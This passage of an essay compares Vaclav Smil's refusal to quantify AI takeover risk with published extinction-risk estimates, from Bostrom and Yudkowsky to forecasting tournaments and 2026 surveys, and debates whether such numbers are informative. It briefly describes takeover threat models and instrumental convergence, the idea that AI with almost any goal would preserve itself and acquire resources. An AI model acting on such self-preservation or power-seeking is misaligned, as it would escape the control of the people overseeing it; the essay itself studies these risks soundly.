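His list is a reasonable test of Andreessen's promise but not of AI's dangers, since a technology can do nothing for malnutrition and still cause a disaster. He was also fairly sure of his forecast about society, crime and politics, which is bolder than anything he claimed in 2005, when he said that nobody could know the odds.

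Smil drew his main evidence from the physical economy. The world of 2024, he wrote, was "just a version of the world of 1974", with the same large steam turbines, blast furnaces, cement kilns and diesel ships, all somewhat more efficient. He accepted that computing was the most important exception. That matters a great deal for a forecast about AI, because AI is a product of computing and can spread through offices, banks and armies without any change in how steel is made.

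In the more recent webinar he was less scornful. He still thought AI was in an early phase of hype, and compared it to personal computers and the internet, which people had expected to transform everything but which had done so only partly. Even a partial transformation on that scale would be a big one. He trusted estimates of AI's growth for only a year or two ahead and considered anything five years out highly speculative, which made him as agnostic as he had been in 2005. Asked which uses of AI should get priority for electricity, he put health care and long-term care first and reducing food waste second. His first health care example was diagnosis, the task he had used in 2023 to show how badly AI had failed.

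## How does his position compare with later estimates of AI risk?

Smil appears never to have published a probability for machine takeover. He came closest when he remarked that nobody could tell a 75% chance from a 0.75% one. Because he declined to give an estimate, his position can't be compared numerically with those of researchers who have put a number on AI risk. Some of their estimates predate his article, and many more have appeared since.

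### Estimates from Smil's own time

Smil cited *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the simulation argument. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He thought it misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%, but gave no date by which it might happen and no separate figure for AI. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation, if people are living in one.

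Bostrom and Smil used similar rates for impacts by kilometre-sized asteroids, with Bostrom assuming one every 500,000 years and Smil one every 400,000. They differed over how to treat risks when there are no past events to count. Bostrom's example was the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because people at the time had some reason to fear the disaster and had to decide using their best estimate.

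Bostrom also warned of a "good-story bias", which makes people overrate dangers they know from films and novels. This gives some support to Smil's suspicion of anything close to science fiction. The theme of dangerous machines is old, and *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. But Bostrom noted that stories usually have human heroes who defeat the robots. Hardly any film shows humanity going extinct without warning, so fiction may make that outcome seem less likely than it is.

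*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008) included a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The volume came out in the same year as Smil's book, probably too late for him to use. Some people doubted an "intelligence explosion" because AI had progressed so slowly, an objection much like Smil's complaint about promises going back to the 1920s. Yudkowsky answered them with an example from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from splitting atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

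The crucial quantity was k, the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers. The physicists added material slowly, but once k passed 1 the reaction sustained itself, and at 1.0006 its intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI able to improve itself might cross a similar threshold. If each improvement leads on average to k others and k is below 1, one improvement eventually produces a total of

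1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.9994 that is about 1,670 improvements, after which the process dies out. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit.

The analogy shows that slow research can lead to a sudden jump, but not that AI has such a threshold. Fermi calculated beforehand that his pile would reach k = 1 between layers 56 and 57. Nobody can do that calculation for AI, and Yudkowsky declined to offer "narrow confidence intervals" for how fast it might improve. In an earlier draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) conceded that AI has no actuarial statistics like those for asteroid strikes, but he did not think this was a reason to ignore the danger. He therefore accepted much of Smil's premise but drew the opposite conclusion.

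In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median answers were 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for human extinction. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

These figures are weak evidence of what experts in general believed. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and did not report how many people answered. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. Beard and Torres also describe the early field as resting on a techno-utopian outlook, and people who expect technology to become immensely powerful are likely to expect larger dangers as well as larger benefits. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank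 answers, and if some of those meant zero, the medians are too high.

### Estimates since 2008

Later surveys reached many more people. In 2017, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence, according to *xrisk questions*, a database of published estimates. The largest survey, in autumn 2023, drew on 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that its organizers used four wordings to ask about the chance of something like human extinction. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. One wording set a limit of 100 years.

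In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% by 2120. "Unaligned" means that the AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Its organizers rewarded them for persuading each other as well as for making forecasts. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The gap between the two groups narrowed little over months of discussion.

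The same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, has since asked about much smaller disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its May and June 2026 survey of forecasters on the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. This time the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, giving a 70% chance compared with the experts' 62%. Superforecasters evidently do expect AI to cause harm. Their low figures in the tournament reflected doubt that the harm would extend to everyone.

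People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question, as worded, was not limited to AI. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He judged the risk from current models to be low. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has by contrast put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01% and said an asteroid is more likely to do so.

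| Who | When | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2002 (history) | Existential disaster, any cause | None stated | At least 25% |
| Oxford conference participants | 2008 (history) | At least 1 million deaths from AI | 2100 | 10% |
| Oxford conference participants | 2008 (history) | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2017 (history) | "Extremely bad" outcome from AI | Long run | 5% |
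| Toby Ord | 2020 (history) | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2120 | About 10% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 (history) | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 (history) | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 (history) | Extinction or similar from AI | 100 years or none | 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| Yann LeCun | By 2024 | Extinction from AI | None stated | Under 0.01% |
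| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Experts | May–June 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 70% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction from AI | About 2036 | Over 10% |

The estimates for extinction alone run from under 0.01% to over 10%, a factor of more than 1,000. Smil's 0.75% and 75% differ by a factor of 100, so if anything he understated the disagreement.

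The medians look steadier, at 5% in three surveys from 2008, 2017 and 2023, but that consistency may not be very reassuring. Between the last two surveys, AI went from mastering board games to holding conversations and writing programs, yet the median stayed the same. Researchers may have learned nothing about the danger from these advances, or many of them may use 5% as a conventional figure for something unlikely but worth worrying about.

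### Comparing unlike figures

Smil's question covered fifty years, while most of these estimates cover a longer period. If the risk is the same every year, an estimate P for a horizon of H years converts to fifty years as

1 − (1 − P)^(50/H)

Over fifty years, Ord's 10% per century becomes 1 − √0.9, or about 5%. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100 becomes 1.9%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 0.24%. The superforecasters' figure is still more than twice the combined chance of the four natural hazards for which Smil calculated probabilities, and his figures covered any occurrence of those events, whether or not it caused human extinction. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* lists a 1996 estimate by the philosopher John Leslie of a 30% chance of human extinction from all causes over the next five centuries. That is 3.5% over fifty years, so Leslie's 30% implies a smaller risk per year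 than Ord's 10%.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is reasonable for asteroids, because people don't affect how many are headed for Earth, at least until someone learns to deflect them. It is a poor assumption for AI, because the risk of takeover depends on how capable the systems are. For most of the past century they were too weak to take over anything, so the yearly risk was close to zero. It may rise steeply as systems improve, and may later fall if researchers learn to control them or governments stop people from building the most dangerous ones.

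The fifty-year risk implied by these estimates depends heavily on when the danger comes. If Ord's 10% is correct for the century to 2120, the chance for the first fifty years could be anywhere from zero, with all the danger after 2070, to 10%, with all of it before. If Hubinger's 10% for the next ten years also applied to every later decade, the risk would be 41% over fifty years and 65% over a century, but someone who thinks the next ten years unusually dangerous need not believe that every later decade will be as bad.

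Hubinger's estimate can be compared directly with Smil's because the decade to 2036 falls within the period Smil considered. Anyone who accepts that estimate must also put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2058 above 10%. That is close to Smil's 15 to 20% for a transformational war and hundreds of times his estimates for asteroids and volcanoes.

The estimates differ in the outcomes they cover as well as in their time horizons. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, distinguishes extinction from existential risk, which also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and from global catastrophe, a looser term for serious damage worldwide. Smil's category of fatal discontinuities, which includes World War II, is closest to global catastrophe. That war killed about 3% of humanity, so an estimate for extinction is too narrow for his question. An estimate for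 existential catastrophe is also too narrow in most respects, but it is too broad in one, because it includes machines permanently taking control without killing many people.

For natural pandemics, participants in the Oxford survey thought a million deaths 1,200 times as likely as extinction (60% against 0.05%). For AI, the ratio was only two to one. They gave a billion deaths from AI the same 5% chance as extinction, so they apparently thought an AI disaster would either stay fairly small or kill everyone. On that view, lowering the death threshold to Smil's level would raise an estimate for AI only modestly. The tournament results suggest a larger increase, because both groups thought an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was at least four times as likely as extinction.

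The survey's 10% chance of AI killing at least a million people is probably the estimate from Smil's own time that best matches his question. At a constant rate, that is about 5.5% over fifty years, roughly a quarter of his upper figure for war. A million deaths is an imperfect substitute for changing world history, though. The same participants gave a 98% chance to wars killing a million people by 2100, and Smil left several wars of that size off his list.

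An event that kills 50 people would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold but fall far short of Smil's. The institute's 62% and 70% figures mean that forecasters expect serious accidents or attacks, which is compatible with almost any view about AI takeover.

How researchers ask the question also affects the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more weight when it is listed separately. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that used open questions instead of asking for the probability of a given disaster. The 3% in the title is a share of researchers, whereas the 5% from the 2023 survey is a probability, so the two results don't conflict. A researcher could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still not mention it when asked what worries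 them.

The article also reports that only 21% of surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Those most familiar with such theories worried most, but the survey can't show whether studying the theories made them worry or whether they studied them because they were already worried. The same doubt applies to the 25% from the summit, whose attendees had chosen to work on the problem.

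### Do numbers for unprecedented events carry information?

Smil's reason for withholding a figure has support from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. A well-tested theory could supply a probability instead, as physics does for the path of an asteroid, but nobody has such a theory of AI takeover. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing a judgement as a number does not make it more accurate.

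People usually judge forecasters by their track records, but this hardly works for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If the disaster does not happen, the first will have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.9999, a difference of about 1%. It would take hundreds of similar questions to tell them apart. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on elections, prices and conflicts, and their skill may not carry over to extinction risks.

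Some researchers have nevertheless tried to base estimates on past frequencies. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked at what happens to existing species when a far more capable one appears. His cases included large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and island birds lost to invasive mammals. The share of species driven extinct ranged from 0 to 67% across the cases, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%.

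This is close to Smil's own method, and it shows why he did not apply it to AI. The two averages differ by a factor of 13, although they summarize the same cases. The choice of cases matters even more. Humans did not design mammoths' predators, and mammoths could not test them first or turn them off. Someone who compared AI with earlier machines instead of new species would find a frequency of zero. The exercise is still somewhat useful because it makes the judgement visible and lets critics dispute each step.

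The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states it. Imagine a safety measure that costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of an AI disaster by a tenth. If the disaster would do $100 trillion in damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the measure is worth its cost whenever

P × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

or whenever P is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive acts as if the chance were lower than that. One that adopts it acts as if the chance were higher. Declining to name a number does not avoid the choice.

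This reply is right that decision-makers need some probability, but it doesn't show that surveys supply a good one. It does show that a decision may need much less precision than the critics suppose, since 0.75% and 75% both exceed the threshold and lead to the same action. Bostrom made a similar point in 2002, when he wrote that even a chance of about 1% would justify serious attention. But the damage and the effect of the measure are guesses too. If the measure would reduce the risk by a thousandth instead of a tenth, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 10%, and the decision then depends on whether one accepts the estimates of superforecasters or of people like Hubinger.

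Numerical estimates are most useful for revealing disagreements that people miss when they use only words. Two people can both call AI takeover "unlikely" while one means 10% and the other 0.01%, and they should support very different policies. Smil's phrase "close to science fiction" is similarly vague, so a reader can't tell whether he thought machine takeover was less likely than an asteroid impact.

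### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts about extinction, and the 2022 tournament included several. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

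Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who gave the lower estimates of extinction, were further off. That is a reason, though not a strong one, to give their 0.38% estimate somewhat less weight. The organizers found little or no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, and a system can excel at mathematics without becoming dangerous.

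AI researchers have also changed their minds about timing. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that such dates were never very firm.

Kurzweil's optimism is harder to grade. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he scored his own predictions in 2010 and found 86% of them accurate, while some independent assessors gave much lower figures. A forecaster who grades his own predictions can count vague ones as successes. The tournament's record is better evidence because its questions had definite dates and thresholds. Its forecasters commonly underestimated AI progress, but nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of AI catastrophes.
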